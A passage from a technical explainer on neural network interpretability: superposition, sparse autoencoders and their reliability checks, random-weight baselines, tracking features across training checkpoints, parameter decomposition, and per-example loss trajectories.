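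A space with more dimensions can hold many more features. In 768 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of 0.036. If 20 features are active at once, they change the reading of any other feature by only about √20 × 0.036 ≈ 0.16, compared with a reading of 1 when that feature is present.

In superposition, units no longer correspond one-to-one with feature directions. In the example with three features, the first coordinate changes with all three and the second with two, so neither represents a single feature. Measuring each unit's alignment with reference directions separately would show only mixtures of features, although the layer as a whole represents each feature in a different direction.

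However, a unit that responds to several features doesn't prove superposition. Barez and colleagues describe superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and cite work in which units respond to several features even though the network has enough units for each feature to have its own. The ten-cluster network, which has as many units as clusters, is another example.

### Sparse autoencoders

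If features are directions that don't match individual units, researchers have to find them another way, such as by training a sparse autoencoder on a layer's outputs.

1. Run the model on a large amount of text and save the activation vector h at one layer for every token.
2. Compute a long list of feature strengths, z = ReLU(W_in h + b), often 32 or 64 times as long as h.
3. Rebuild h as the sum z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, where each d_i is a learned direction.
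4. Adjust all the weights to reduce the squared error plus a penalty on the total of z. Alternatively, keep only the k largest strengths and set the rest to zero.

The directions usually have a fixed length of 1. Otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty without using fewer features, by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction. The same kind of rescaling makes the length of a ReLU unit's weight vector uninformative.

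The learned directions take the place of the cluster centres in the weight plot, but they depend on the starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B. Just 30% of the features were shared between runs that differed only in the random seed.

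Good reconstruction is poor evidence that a sparse autoencoder has found the correct directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four types of autoencoder on activation vectors generated from 3,200 known random directions in 100 dimensions. About 20 directions were active at a time, and some were active far more often than others. All four types reproduced about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, mostly the frequent ones. The fourth, which keeps a fixed number of features for each input, recovered 43%. When all the directions were equally frequent, the fourth type recovered 99.9% of them, while one of the others found only 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

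### Interpretable features in random models

Researchers often name a feature by showing a language model the text that activates it most and asking the model to explain the feature. They then test whether the explanation predicts where else the feature is active. Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied this test to Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They trained autoencoders on the finished models and on versions with random weights. The scores were similar in many settings, but differed more in the smallest models.

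Random weights can pass such a test because they preserve differences present in the input, which is also why ten random hidden units could already separate the ten clusters. In an untrained version of Pythia-6.9B, one feature fired on the word "trainers" and another on "papers", and both are easy to explain. When Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, the scores fell to nearly chance.

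Heap and colleagues did separate the trained models from the random ones with another measure, how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract features, while in random models the features stayed tied to one or a few tokens. So autoencoders may still find something in trained models that random models lack, but the usual interpretability score can't demonstrate it.

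Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. They fixed the directions d_i at random values in one version and the encoder in another. In a third, they let each direction move but kept its cosine with its random starting point at 0.8 or more. On the language model Gemma-2-2B, these baselines scored close to normal autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on a test of editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72).

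The third version is less random than it sounds, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a real feature. In this model's 2,304 dimensions, that is 29 standard deviations above chance. For this reason, the two fully frozen versions are cleaner controls. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that autoencoders may train in something like the lazy regime.

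### Comparing checkpoints

To watch features form, researchers apply these dictionaries to several checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. If two dictionaries are trained separately, the same feature can have a different number in each. The dictionaries can also differ for reasons unrelated to the model's training, as can maps computed separately for each epoch. Researchers have three main ways to deal with these problems.

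The simplest method is to use one dictionary throughout training. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) encodes every checkpoint of a training run with the same autoencoder and measures how much each feature's average activation has changed. This keeps the reference directions fixed, like the centres in a weight plot. However, the dictionary can't represent a new direction properly unless it already contains a similar one.

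A crosscoder learns one shared set of features from several checkpoints, with a separate direction for each feature at each checkpoint. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) trains crosscoders on checkpoints of Pythia-1B saved after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. One feature detects the word ending "-ans", and its relative effect on the model's behaviour falls from 0.53 to 0.33 to 0.15 across the three checkpoints. Replacing the real activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction usually raises the loss by less than 0.2. When the checkpoints are far apart in training, the loss rises by about 0.35 and more of the shared features go unused.

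Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, train a separate autoencoder at each of seven checkpoints and match features by when they fire. They treat two features as the same if their activations on 20,000 token positions correlate at 0.5 or higher. In Pythia-160M, this gives 51 features that persist through most of training. At step 1,000 of 143,000, the firing patterns of these features are already close to their final ones, but their directions are still almost unrelated to the final ones. A plot of directions would therefore miss these features early in training. The cosine between a feature's early and final directions also can't show whether the feature has turned within a stable representation or the whole representation has changed around it.

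About 35% of the persistent features are already weakly active before the first training step, so training partly strengthened existing structure. Separately trained dictionaries share only some of their features, so a feature that seems to disappear may just be missing from the next dictionary. Stecher and colleagues repeated the analysis from other starting weights as a control.

They also removed all 51 persistent features at once, which raised the loss by 0.90. Removing 49 similarly broad features that had not persisted raised it by 0.57, but the confidence intervals overlap (0.51 to 1.26 and 0.27 to 0.90). The gap is clearer in Pythia-410M, where the increases were 0.52 and 0.14. Removing narrow features had almost no effect in the smaller model, but in Pythia-410M it raised the loss by 0.24, more than removing the broad features that had not persisted. Persistent features seem to matter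 most in both models, but the order of the other two groups differs between them.

### Decomposing the weights themselves

Sparse autoencoders describe a layer's outputs, not the weights that produce them. Since 2025, another group of methods has split the weights directly. They write a weight matrix as a sum of simple parts:

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + …

Each component responds to its input along the direction V and writes the result along U. A first-layer weight matrix already has this form, with one component per hidden unit, where V is the unit's weight vector and U is nonzero only at that unit. Plotting these weight vectors therefore assumes that the hidden units are the right components, while a decomposition is used to look for better ones.

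Any weight matrix can be written as a sum of components in infinitely many ways. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), which introduced an early version of the approach, notes that components can add up to the original weights and still have nothing to do with how the network works. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) therefore requires that the components add up to the original weights, that each input use as few of them as possible, and that each component be simple.

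Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, add a stricter test. A second network predicts which components each input needs, and removing the others, fully or partly and in any combination, must not change the output. Without this rule, a decomposition could have one component for every training example and act as a lookup table. The training procedure searches for the combination of removals that changes the output most.

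The ten-cluster network shows what such a method might find. After perfect averaging, the five positive units have the same weight vector S₊, so their part of the weight matrix is uS₊ᵀ, where u = (1, 1, 1, 1, 1). This part can be treated as a single component or as the sum of five, uμ₁ᵀ + … + uμ₅ᵀ. For an input from cluster 1, only the first of these five terms is needed, because the others add only noise. Bushnaq and colleagues penalise components that are active on many inputs, which favours the split into five. A decomposition could therefore recover the individual cluster centres without being given them, even though no unit's weight vector points at any one of them. A decoupled network would give the same directions V, and only the directions U would show whether one unit or all five respond to a cluster.

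Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They allowed 38,912 components, of which 9,972 were in use after training, and the model needed an average of 205 per token. With only the needed components, the loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after only about 12% of its training.

The main weakness is the removal test. After a 20-step search for a damaging combination of supposedly unneeded components, the KL divergence between the new and original predictions was 0.83 (it is zero for identical predictions). After 160 steps, it was 25.3. Bushnaq and colleagues think the method can become more robust, but they don't aim for complete robustness, because a long enough search can exploit small interference between components that hardly matter in practice.

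They also tested whether a language model could pick out the odd one among examples that activate a component, and the components scored about as well as those of competing methods. Random models can score well on similar tests, so decomposing an untrained copy in the same way would be a useful control.

These components could also help track training. Bushnaq and colleagues propose expressing each gradient update as a combination of changes to existing components, plus anything new. If the components come from the finished model, the reference directions are chosen with hindsight, as they are when filters are coloured by their final groups.

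### Tracking what the network gets right

ICLR Blogposts describes a way to follow training that uses only the loss on individual examples, so it needs no reference directions in the weights or activations. The method computes the loss on the same n examples at each checkpoint, which gives a vector with n entries per checkpoint. It then applies principal component analysis to these vectors and plots each checkpoint as a point on the first two components.

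The path is straight if a network learns both halves of the examples at the same rate, and has a right-angled corner if it learns one half and then the other. In the blog post's example, a one-layer transformer learns to add two numbers modulo 113 over 500 epochs, and the path changes direction just as the network starts to generalise.

The examples replace the reference directions, so the plot can't show changes in behaviour on kinds of example missing from the sample. The plot also needs a random baseline, because even a random path can look organised. For a long random walk in many dimensions, the first two principal components capture about 61% and 15% of the variance, and the walk plotted on them is a smooth arc that bends halfway through. A sharp corner that coincides with a change in accuracy is therefore much better evidence than a smooth curve.

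The principal components don't show which examples caused the turn. Barez and colleagues describe a method called POLCA that groups examples whose losses change in similar ways. It has found groups that a network learns abruptly with no corresponding change in the average loss.

The blog post also tracks summary statistics of the weights, such as their average size and variance. A hidden Markov model, which divides a sequence into a few recurring states, splits the same training run into three phases using only these statistics. The phases roughly match memorisation, generalisation and convergence. The statistics keep information about length that a direction plot discards, but they can't show what the network has learned in each phase.

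As in the two-class case, losses can change later than the weights. Barez and colleagues cite work on modular addition in which the part of the network that generalises grows gradually while the test loss is still high. To measure this growth, researchers had to work out the finished network's algorithm and then look for it at earlier checkpoints. Per-example losses can be measured without knowing the algorithm, but they would not show this growth until it affected the predictions.
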